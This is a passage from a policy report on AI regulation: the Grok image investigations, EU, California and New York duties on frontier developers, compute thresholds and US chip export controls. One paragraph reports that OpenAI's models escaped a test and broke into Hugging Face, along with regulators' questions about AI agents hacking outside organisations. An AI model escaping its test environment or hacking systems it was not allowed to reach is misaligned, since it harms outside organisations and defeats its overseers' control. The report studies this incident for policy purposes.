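The Act mainly covers content that users share with one another or find through search. It therefore covers X, but generally not images that someone makes privately in the separate Grok app. The exception is pornographic images, for which the service's duty is limited to checking users' ages. Ofcom (2026) said in February that it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone app. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces British data-protection law, opened its own investigation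 into both companies.

In October Ofcom narrowed its investigation of X to illegal content and related complaints, according to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). It had found that some accounts could see pornography on X without an age check, which X fixed immediately. Ofcom noted that this flaw was not directly related to the reports about Grok that had led to the investigation. It had still reached no finding on those reports after nine months.

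The European Commission opened a case on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law for online platforms. It is examining whether X properly assessed the risks of adding Grok to its service, according to *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026).

**In the United States**, the attorneys general of Virginia and Oregon sued on 23 November 2026, eleven months after the button appeared. Both allege that the companies misled consumers about Grok's safeguards. Oregon also argues that offering Grok with such weak safeguards was an unlawful trade practice (Popular AI, 2026, *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation*). Virginia is seeking $2,500 for each wilful violation, which would come to $25 million if it proved 10,000 of them (Barmann, 2026, *Two States File Lawsuits Against X and SpaceX Over Sexualized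 Images*). The company says that explicit images of real people made without consent have no place on X or in Grok, and that the authorities should prosecute the individuals who try to make them.

The biggest measured change in Grok came before any regulator had reached a finding. On 8 January xAI blocked the Grok account on X from making sexualised images of identifiable people and restricted its image tool to paying users. It extended the block to its other versions of Grok on 14 January. AI Forensics, another nonprofit, found that the share of sampled Grok images showing people in minimal clothing fell from over half in late December to about 10 percent in mid-January. Ofcom had contacted X by then, but there was also an international outcry, and nobody can say how much each contributed to the fall.

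Later progress is harder to measure. X told the Canadian commissioner that its changes had cut violations by about half, but he pointed out that the starting total was unclear. xAI said it had no reliable way to count the harmful images made in its standalone app. *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (The News International, 2026), citing Reuters, reported that Grok still produced sexualised images on request, even when users said the subjects had not consented. It did not say when the tests took place.

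Since 2 December 2026 the AI Act has banned AI systems that make sexually explicit images of people without their consent. EU regulators no longer have to rely on laws about personal data or the duties of online platforms to address this harm.

### Duties on frontier developers

Anyone with an account could see what Grok was doing. The laws on frontier developers deal partly with dangers that may appear only inside the companies, so they rely more on reporting.

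The EU's AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act identifies mainly by the computing power used to train them, must also test them for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks they find, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. Most companies can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice. Under the code, a developer has two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm.

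*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents, test models, order changes, restrict a model's sale and impose fines. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when these powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026).

The AI Office has mainly asked questions so far. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents some of the providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Providers of systemic-risk models got additional questions. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, reports more than 30 recipients but dates the requests to 1 September.

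The first hard case is the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post. The Commission has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many times their AI agents have hacked outside organisations, where those incidents affected the EU and what the companies have changed.

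Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) noted that it is uncertain whether the Act applies to such incidents. The Act exempts research and testing that a developer does before putting a model on the market. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but OpenAI had not intended its test to reach the outside world. If the exemption applies, the duty to report would not yet have begun when this harm occurred.

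California's SB 53 has a different gap. Developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the state, but a loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. That helps explain why OpenAI did not have to report the break-in. Large developers must, however, regularly send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks they see in using their models internally. They must also publish a safety framework, and the law protects employees who report dangers.

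New York's RAISE Act is similar but has a much shorter reporting deadline. The state has already opened registration for developers, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

| | EU rules on systemic-risk models | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforceable from | 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Main duties fall on | Providers of models selected mainly by training compute | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million |
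| Deadline for reporting an incident | 2 to 15 days under the code of practice, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if it puts lives in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | €15 million or 3 percent of turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

The largest companies face much higher fines in the EU than under state law. A developer with annual revenue of $10 billion could be fined $300 million in the EU, but only $1 million for a first violation in New York. State penalties may still matter, since few companies want an attorney general to publicly accuse them of hiding a safety incident, but the fines are too small to outweigh much commercial pressure.

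Under SB 53, a developer writes its own safety framework, and the state can penalise it for breaking the promises it makes there. This lets the rules keep up with the technology, but a developer can reduce its risk of penalties by promising less. Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. It is the first state law to do so, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The governor signed it in July 2026, and it takes effect at the start of 2027.

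### Federal bills

Members of Congress have proposed several national regimes, which differ mainly in who tests a model and who can stop its release.

Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act on 24 September 2026. Mills reported that the bill would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Department of Commerce, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. At that maximum rate, the penalty for a single violation would exceed New York's maximum for a first offence after four days.

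An older bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, goes further. Introduced by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal in September 2025, it would require developers of the most advanced systems to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme. A company that released a system without taking part would pay at least $1 million a day.

Anthropic has circulated its own bill, which Politico published in October 2026. The bill would not require outside evaluators to have a licence, and it would let the government block a model only if it convinced a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the proposal weaker than the main bill already before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

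The court requirement would protect developers from arbitrary decisions, but it would put the burden of proof on the government when the developer holds much of the evidence about an unreleased model. If evaluators need no licence, the quality of their evaluations also depends heavily on who chooses them and what the developer lets them see.

Anthropic's bill would also override some state laws. The company called this part "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it. If the final wording is broad, it could cancel duties in California, New York and Illinois before Illinois's audits begin.

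Any bill that Congress does not pass by 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. The next Congress may be more receptive. Democrats won both chambers in November, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres, according to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises.

### What regulators can check for themselves

Controls on chips and electricity cannot single out harmful computation and would have done little to help Mobley or the people in Grok's images. An applicant-screening program may need little computing power, and cutting off Grok's electricity would also have stopped all its harmless uses.

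Regulators can often test a product like Grok without the company's cooperation. Ofcom did this in February and March 2026, using accounts and devices it controlled, according to Digital Policy Alert. AI Forensics could measure the change in Grok's images because so many of them were public. Workday's software is harder to examine from outside, because an investigator would need to know how it treated thousands of real applicants.

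Activity inside a frontier developer is even harder to observe. The EU has opened a whistleblower tool, a public complaint form and a reporting channel for companies that build on other firms' models. These help only if somebody knows of a problem and is willing to report it.

In November 2026, several civil-society groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament warned EU leaders in an open letter that the Act's most demanding duties rely on what developers declare about themselves. Uuk reports that the signatories want the EU to follow its information requests with evaluations and, where necessary, fines or removal from the market. They also want it to be able to verify developers' claims about test results and compute use. Officials need access to the model to check test results. Compute use is easier to check when the developer rents its chips, because the cloud provider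 keeps its own records.

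## Setting a compute threshold

A compute threshold is a number of computing operations set in law. A developer whose training run exceeds it takes on duties, such as notifying a government or testing the model. The number of operations does not measure danger, but legislators use it because a developer can calculate it before training starts, when there is no model to test yet.

Ideally, a legislature would start from a worrying ability, find the smallest training run that has produced it and set the threshold somewhat lower. A high threshold may let a dangerous model escape scrutiny, while a low one burdens harmless developers and gives the regulator more models than it can examine, so the legislature would also have to decide which mistake is worse. In practice, policymakers have chosen powers of ten near the largest models of the day. By outside estimates, GPT-4, the leading model of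 2023, took a little over 10^25 FLOP to train, which put it just above the EU's threshold. Biden's threshold was ten times higher than the EU's, above every model known at the time.

### Estimating the size of a run

The usual estimate of the compute used to pretrain a language model is C = 6ND, where C is the total number of operations, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text.

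The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. To predict the next token, the computer multiplies by each parameter and adds the result to a running total, which is two operations. It then works backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter contributed to the error, which takes about four more.

Suppose a model has 500 billion parameters and its developer trains it on 15 trillion tokens:

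- 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP

That is above the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations but less than half the American threshold of 10^26. The same model would cross the EU threshold after 3.3 trillion tokens and the American one after 33 trillion.

Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for these models N counts only the active parameters. If the model above used 50 billion parameters for each token, training it on the same text would take 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP. It would then fall below both thresholds, despite being just as large on disk.

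Outsiders can easily get these inputs wrong. In a LessWrong discussion, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), the commenter Vladimir Nesov explained how he had revised his guesses about Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 models. He had assumed 650 billion active parameters and 120 tokens per active parameter, which gives 3 × 10^26 FLOP. After Anthropic released new information, he changed this to about 450 billion active parameters and 60 tokens per active parameter, or 7 × 10^25 FLOP. His two guesses fall on opposite sides of the American threshold, so a regulator needs the developer's own figures.

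A regulator with access to the data centre could check those figures against the number of chips, their speed and the length of the run. It would also need to know the number format, because older Nvidia chips typically handle 8-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit ones, and Nesov puts the ratio at 4.4 for Nvidia's newer Rubin chips. American thresholds count every operation equally, whatever its precision, so an inspector who wrongly assumed 16-bit training on Rubin chips could underestimate the total more than fourfold.

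The formula also leaves out the compute used for reinforcement learning. SB 53 adds that compute, and any used for later fine-tuning, to the compute used in the original training run. The EU's AI Act likewise refers to the cumulative computation used for training.

### The lines in law

| Rule | Line | What crossing it triggers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110, models | 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Reports to the US government on training, security and safety tests | October 2023 to January 2025 |
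| Executive Order 14110, clusters | 10^20 operations a second in one data centre | A report of the cluster's location and computing power | October 2023 to January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Notice to the Commission and the duties for systemic-risk models | Enforceable since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 operations | Incident reports and a basic transparency report, with further duties for companies whose revenue exceeds $500 million | In force since January 2026 |

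Executive Order 14110 set a separate, lower compute threshold for biology models because a specialised model can be dangerous at a much smaller size. Even that threshold would not have covered AlphaFold 2. Developers whose models exceeded either threshold had to report their test results and describe how they protected the model weights from theft.

The cluster rule was based on computing speed, so it applied to a data centre's owner whether or not anyone was training a large model there. It covered machines in a single data centre that were linked by connections faster than 100 gigabits a second. A cluster at the speed threshold would need 12 days at top speed to perform 10^26 operations, or about a month at 40 percent of top speed. Colossus 2 now has roughly fifteen times the threshold capacity. All the order's thresholds were interim values that applied until the Department of Commerce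 chose its own, which it had not done when Trump revoked the order.

The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has systemic risk. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks and can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate models below that threshold. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, contrasts this power with the American state bills. It finds that those bills often combine a high compute threshold, inspired by Biden's order, with a test of revenue or computing cost.

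SB 53 has two tiers. A developer that exceeds 10^26 operations is a "frontier developer" and must report critical safety incidents. One that also exceeds $500 million in revenue is a "large frontier developer". According to the National Law Review, only large frontier developers have to maintain a safety framework and review it every year. An analysis by the California Legislature adds that developers that meet only the compute test can publish a less detailed transparency report. Summaries often merge the two tiers. For example, the California Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) describes the law as applying to developers that exceed both thresholds.

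Among current models, xAI's Grok 4, trained with an estimated 5 × 10^26 FLOP, exceeds every general threshold in the table. A model trained with the amount of compute in Nesov's revised guess for Claude Opus 4 would exceed only the EU's.

The 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP thresholds will probably both cover many more models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts 165 models above 10^25 FLOP and 81 above 10^26 by the end of 2028, with more added each year than the year before. If all 165 were on the European market, the EU's model-evaluation unit, with its staff of 36, would have more than four models per person.

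### Whether compute tracks risk

The machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker concludes that compute thresholds written into law are shortsighted and will probably fail to reduce risk. Her reason, quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), is that the relationship between compute and risk is "highly uncertain and rapidly changing".

A model can become more capable without a larger training run of its own. A developer can train a small model on the outputs of a bigger one (distillation) and keep much of the bigger model's ability. Fine-tuning, which adapts a finished model to a new purpose, typically takes less than 1 percent of the compute used in pretraining. A model can also do better by computing for longer on each answer, which could stop training-compute thresholds from working, according to *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025).

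Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, treat techniques such as fine-tuning and distillation as gaps that better drafting could narrow. They still defend thresholds as an easy, if imperfect, way to pick out potentially dangerous models for further attention. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, tried to cover fine-tuning. It would have let a state agency set a separate compute threshold from 2027 for fine-tuned versions of covered models, if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million (AGORA, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*). Distillation, which trains a small model on a large model's outputs, is harder to cover because the law would have to say how much of the large model's compute to attribute to the small one.

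Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), give a more general reply to Hooker. They see a threshold as an initial filter for picking out models that deserve a closer look from the regulator, and they would use tests of what a model can do to decide what happens next. On this view it matters little if a large model turns out to be harmless, since its developer has paid only for some tests and paperwork.

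Using a compute threshold as a first filter, with tests afterwards, answers only half of Hooker's objection. The tests can clear harmless models above the threshold, but they will miss dangerous models below it because those are never tested. The case for the threshold therefore depends on dangerous abilities appearing first in models above it, and on the regulator using the time before they appear in smaller models.

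After his veto, Newsom commissioned experts to report on frontier AI. They concluded in June 2025 that fixed thresholds are both too narrow and too broad, according to a summary by the law firm FBM. A small model that helps design malware should attract scrutiny, while a larger one that a company uses only to analyse its business data might not need any. Newsom had similarly warned in his veto message, which KQED quotes, that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models "could give the public a false sense of security".

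### Frontier models below the line

In December 2026 Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. He wrote that public estimates of their training compute were typically too high, and that better algorithms had contributed most to the recent growth in models' abilities. The totals include reinforcement learning, as Anthropic's Sam McCandlish clarified on social media, so Anthropic did not get below 10^26 FLOP by leaving out part of the training.

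This is the strongest evidence so far against a fixed line at 10^26. A threshold meant to identify frontier models would have missed several, without the developer needing a loophole. SB 53 may still cover Anthropic, because the law applies to any company that has trained at least one model above the line, and Nesov thinks Anthropic's largest models, Claude Mythos and Claude Fable, probably qualify. But some duties apply to each frontier model separately, so Anthropic would not have to publish a transparency report for a new Claude model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, however capable it was.

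The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP has held up better because it can cover models well under 10^26 FLOP. Kaplan did not give a compute figure for each model, so some of the smaller ones may fall below both thresholds.

Kaplan called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. It can remain important even if individual training runs shrink, because a company can use more compute on the experiments that make smaller runs possible. Final runs already account for a small part of the compute developers use. A legal threshold that considers one run at a time does not count the compute used for these experiments.

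### How quickly a fixed line erodes

Algorithmic progress reduces the compute needed to reach a given ability. If the compute needed falls by a factor of r each year, a tenfold drop takes 1 ÷ log₁₀(r) years. The table starts with an ability that needs 10^26 FLOP today, which 29,000 H100 chips can perform in 100 days at the speed assumed earlier.

| Yearly fall in required compute | Time for a tenfold drop | Compute needed after two years | H100s needed for 100 days |
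|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP | 3,200 |
| 6-fold | 1.3 years | 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP | 800 |
| 60-fold | 7 months | 2.8 × 10^22 FLOP | 8 |

Anson Ho and colleagues published the threefold estimate in 2024. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), also with Ho as lead author, put the rate at about sixfold. The last row assumes progress ten times faster than that. After two years, a single standard server could do what now takes a large data centre, and no limit on training compute would be practical to enforce.

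There are signs of a recent acceleration. OpenAI published the log-perplexity of 13 models it has trained since GPT-3.5. This measure is lower when a model gives a higher probability to the words that actually come next. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. OpenAI measured it on text from its own codebase, and larger training runs also lower it, so it is not a direct estimate of algorithmic progress.

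Nesov guesses that new pretraining methods have recently had the same effect as tripling compute. If Claude Fable 5.0 originally took 3 × 10^26 FLOP, which is also a guess, Anthropic could now produce a model of equal ability with about 10^26. That would be a rapid improvement, but finishing the run in 100 days would still take a cluster of tens of thousands of H100s. He therefore disagrees with backslashN, who thinks clusters too small for any treaty to monitor may already be dangerous. Nesov thinks the danger from such clusters depends on how much compute the most dangerous abilities turn out to need.

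Erosion of the threshold matters most if the danger is tied to a fixed level of ability. If a model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous in 2026, an equally capable one will still be dangerous in 2028 unless defences have improved, so the threshold should fall as better algorithms let developers reach that ability with less compute. A legislature might instead want to watch only the most advanced models, because their abilities are the least understood. It would then have to raise the threshold as training runs grow, or the regulator would also end up tracking many models that are already well understood.

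### Whether limits on compute would slow algorithmic progress

Researchers need chips to test their ideas, so a government might hope to slow the erosion by limiting compute. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) tested this against past research. He listed 36 pretraining improvements used in two leading open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese developer DeepSeek's V3. For each, he used the original paper to estimate how many operations the experiments took and how fast the hardware was.

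Many of the improvements took very little compute to develop. The transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models, came out of experiments that used about 4 × 10^19 operations on a machine with eight chips. One H100 working at the speed assumed in the table could repeat them in 28 hours. A quarter of the 36 used a negligible number of operations, because they were faster ways to do the same mathematics and researchers could check them without training a whole model. Some of these still required a lot of hardware. ZeRO, a method for spreading training across many chips, needed hardware about as fast as 50 H100s.

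Barnett then asked which of the improvements researchers could have developed under a cap on compute. About half would have been possible if nobody could use more operations than it took to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, and about the same share if nobody could use more hardware than eight H100s. Such caps would be far stricter than any law now in force. He concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that American export controls are unlikely to slow it in rival countries.

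The study probably underestimates the compute behind these ideas. Published papers leave out most failed experiments, so an idea that took little compute to demonstrate may have come from a company that tried hundreds of others. Later researchers also often had to repeat the work at a larger scale before anyone trusted it. Barnett had no data on reinforcement learning or on methods that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep secret. This may be why his results seem at odds with Kaplan's view of the importance of compute.

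However, researchers under a cap would have economised, perhaps by running smaller experiments, stopping unpromising ones earlier or letting their chips run for longer. Barnett therefore thinks his count exaggerates how many ideas a cap would have prevented.

Caps may have more effect in future. Among improvements that used a significant amount of compute, the number of operations needed for each grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, a typical improvement of this kind in 2028 will take 10^24 operations and about 1,000 H100s. A cap at that level might slow progress, but it would also restrict much ordinary research.

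### Repairing a threshold

The simplest fix is to lower the threshold. On 7 December 2026 Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a member of the California Assembly, introduced AB 1, which would toughen SB 53 and reduce its threshold to 10^25 FLOP, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *RTFB*. A tenfold reduction offsets about two years of algorithmic progress at the threefold annual rate and a little over one year at the sixfold rate. It would also cover more companies, although a revenue test could exempt small ones from the heaviest duties.

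The lower the threshold, the harder it is to police from outside. A training run of 10^25 FLOP needs about 2,900 H100 chips for 100 days and draws roughly 4 megawatts, which would not stand out in an ordinary commercial data centre. A run of 10^24 FLOP, the limit in one proposed treaty, would need only about 290 chips for the same period.

Capability tests measure what legislators care about more directly than compute does. They can catch a small model that is good at hacking and clear a large one that is not. But a test needs a finished or partly trained model, so it comes too late to stop a developer from starting a training run. Regulators also cannot test every model, so they still need some way to choose which ones to test. The EU sets a compute threshold and lets the Commission designate models below it, which addresses this problem fairly well if the Commission finds out about those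 models.

Log-perplexity could serve as a cheaper measure of ability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that companies adopt common limits based partly on it, and promise not to pass each limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reaches a particular milestone. Unlike a limit in FLOP, this one would not need adjusting each time pretraining became more efficient. Kaplan supports work on shared measures but sees drawbacks in log-perplexity. It depends only on pretraining, so a developer could use reinforcement learning to make a model much more capable without changing its measured log-perplexity.

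The remaining option is to regulate by company size. Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal to regulate firms that spend over $1 billion a year on AI research would cover all of Anthropic's models, however efficiently it trained them. Kaplan's remark about research compute supports this approach, since a frontier company will probably keep spending heavily even if its individual training runs get smaller. The proposal would still not cover a small company that caught up while spending less than $1 billion a year.

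The choice of revenue threshold also matters. California's legislators raised the threshold in SB 53 from $100 million to $500 million to answer opponents of the bill, the California Assembly noted in 2025. A developer with revenue of $300 million therefore avoids the heavier duties even if its model is among the world's largest. In November 2026 a state report recommended mandatory baseline standards for all AI companies, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

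Whichever measure a law uses, someone needs the power to update it. The European Commission can change the AI Act's threshold without a new law. California's legislators removed a similar power for the Attorney General from SB 53. Instead, starting in 2027, the state's Department of Technology can only advise them on how to redefine the law's scope. At the sixfold annual rate, the compute needed for a given ability would fall 36-fold during one two-year legislative session.

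Another California bill, SB 27, bases its threshold on both company size and compute. State Senator Josh Becker introduced it alongside AB 1. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) explain in *Analyzing SB 27* that its main limits would apply to a developer that spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research in the past twelve months and has trained at least one model with more than 10^25 FLOP. They support the bill and advised one of its sponsors. The bill would cap the share of a company's compute that goes to frontier research, including experiments, so it would cover spending that a limit on single training runs misses. A company that had once crossed 10^25 FLOP could not escape the limits by training its later models more efficiently, but a new competitor might reach the frontier without crossing that threshold.

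## Controlling who can buy or rent advanced chips

The United States has restricted sales of AI chips to China since October 2022, so its export controls are the longest test so far of regulating AI through infrastructure. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the aim of the controls as limiting the compute that companies based in China can get for frontier models, whether military or civilian. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), a small agency in the Department of Commerce, writes and enforces the rules.

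### How a control is built

Suppose TSMC makes an H100 in Taiwan, and Nvidia sells it to a data centre in Malaysia that rents computers to a Chinese AI company. The chip never enters the United States or China. American law can still apply to the sale, but only if the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has written several kinds of rule that together cover it.

The first step is to classify the chip, for which BIS uses a measure called total processing performance (TPP). TPP is the chip's top speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. It is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, but these are half as long, so the TPP is the same. A data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more is in the most restricted class, which the regulations call 3A090.a.

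The class determines which destinations need a licence. BIS sorts countries into groups, and the most important here is D:5, the group of countries under a US arms embargo. It has more than 20 members, including China, Iran and North Korea. When an export needs a licence, BIS can presume that it will refuse applications or judge them case by case, so a licence requirement is not the same as a ban. BIS can open or close a market by changing how it treats applications, without changing the list of controlled chips.

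The foreign direct product rule extends these requirements to foreign-made chips that depend on American software or technology, as nearly all advanced chips do. The Bureau of Industry and Security again widened the jurisdiction it claims over foreign-made goods in December 2024, with *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024).

An end-use rule requires a licence when the seller knows that the buyer will use the goods for a particular purpose. It applies wherever the buyer is, so it covers sales that rules based only on destination do not. In export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, so a seller cannot protect itself by not asking how the goods will be used.

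Until November 2026, Nvidia could have made the Malaysian sale without a licence. Malaysia was not in a restricted group, the data centre was not Chinese, and no end-use rule applied to renting out computers.

### Four years of changes

| Date | What BIS changed | Result for sales to China |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Required a licence for chips that combined high speed with very fast links to other chips | Stopped the A100 and H100, but not versions with slower links |
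| October 2023 | Dropped the test of link speed and adopted TPP | Stopped the slower-linked versions, but not the new H20 |
| January 2025 | Issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system | None, because BIS never enforced it |
| January 2026 | Began to judge some faster chips case by case | Made sales of the H200 possible |
| November 2026 | Required licences for chips in data centres that serve Chinese companies | Restricts renting as well as buying |

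Nvidia responded to the first two rules by designing chips that fell just outside them. After October 2022 it sold China the H800, which calculated as fast as an H100 but exchanged data with other chips more slowly. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 of them. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2023) closed this gap a year later, and Nvidia then produced the H20, with a TPP of about 2,370. The H20 has only 15 percent of the H100's arithmetic speed, which makes it poor for training. But it reads its memory faster than an H100 does, and memory speed often limits inference, so China could still buy a good chip for running models under a rule written to restrict training.

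The Biden administration tried to control access to advanced chips worldwide through the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule, published as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), would have sorted countries into tiers, letting close allies buy chips freely and limiting how many most other countries could buy. It also controlled the weights of some advanced closed models, so the same law would have regulated a model and the chips that trained it. Companies and allied governments objected. In May 2025 the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule, but it did not formally remove most of it until November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster, companies did not know during those eighteen months which parts of the old guidance still applied.

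The policy on China also changed direction. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence for the H20, and in the summer it agreed to grant licences in return for 15 percent of the revenue. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) went further, making chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second eligible for case-by-case review if the exporter met certain conditions. The bureau named Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900, just under the limit. Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, is well over it.

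The H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100 and more memory. After refusing China the H100 for three years, the government offered to consider licences for the better chip. It could do this because the controls are regulations, which the executive can loosen without Congress's approval.

### The rule of 19 November 2026

In January 2009 BIS advised that providing computing capacity over the internet was not an export, and it confirmed this in 2014. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that American controls therefore did not stop data centres from renting chips to customers who could not legally import them. Nobody was training large language models when BIS gave that advice, but by 2026 a Chinese company could rent thousands of Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia.

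The new rule attaches a condition to the chips rather than reversing the old advice and calling every rental an export. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies based in a D:5 country or Macau. The rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent is based there, such as a Chinese firm's Singaporean subsidiary.

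"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP in total, which converts to a small cluster:

- 12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 for each H100 = about 760 H100s
- 760 chips × 1.4 kilowatts = about 1.1 megawatts

A data centre using Nvidia's newer B200 chips, which each have a TPP of about 36,000, would reach the threshold with about 330 of them, or fewer than five 72-chip racks.

This threshold is far stricter than earlier ones. Biden's 2023 order required owners to report a cluster only if it was about 130 times as fast as this threshold. At the speed assumed in the earlier 10^26 FLOP example, 760 H100s would take more than ten years to finish that training run. But DeepSeek reported that training V3 took 2.8 million chip-hours, which 760 similar chips could supply in about five months. The threshold therefore blocks frontier training by a wide margin, but developers could still train a model like V3, which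 was close to the frontier two years ago, while staying below it.

Operators cannot always avoid the threshold by spreading chips across several buildings, because the rule adds up the compute in "linked data centres". It defines these as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to consider separating the compute that serves Chinese customers from the rest. It expects the way compute is added up to be a major subject of the public comments, due by 19 January 2027.

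The rule still applies after the first sale. A data centre that bought its chips for local customers may also need a licence if it later wants to rent them to a Chinese company above the threshold. Sellers cannot rely on the usual exemption for foreign products with only a small share of American parts.

The United States now requires a licence to export advanced chips to five countries outside the embargoed group: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, determined that chips sent there have a "higher-than-normal risk" of ending up elsewhere, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). Qualifying buyers based in the United States are exempt, though the exporter must report the sale. Amazon could therefore still equip a data centre in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian company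 could.

Data centres that were already serving Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that carry on without one "face future export restrictions". BIS may have no direct power over a Malaysian company that already owns its chips, but it can refuse to let that company buy the next generation. This threat works only as long as the company wants more American chips.

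BIS also makes claims about whether earlier rentals to Chinese companies were legal. Morrison Foerster calls these claims significant but contestable. Companies that relied on the 2009 advice can cite it in response.

The new rule also covers chip factories, which must presume that an advanced chip is a restricted data-centre chip if the US has not approved its designer. It leaves factories and packaging companies fewer ways to overcome that presumption. This addresses an earlier failure, in which large numbers of chips that TSMC had made for a customer turned up in Huawei's AI processors.

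For most customers, whether the rule restricts them depends mainly on where they are based and how much compute they rent. A Chinese drug company and a Chinese weapons laboratory would face the same limit. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses which videos or products to show people. BIS has therefore had to judge at least one use of AI in a rule about hardware, and a data centre that relies on the exemption will need some way to show what its customer is doing.

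According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release. Agencies rarely announce that other departments wrote their regulations. BIS probably did so because it was facing questions at the time about its handling of the largest suspected smuggling case so far.

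### Smuggling and enforcement

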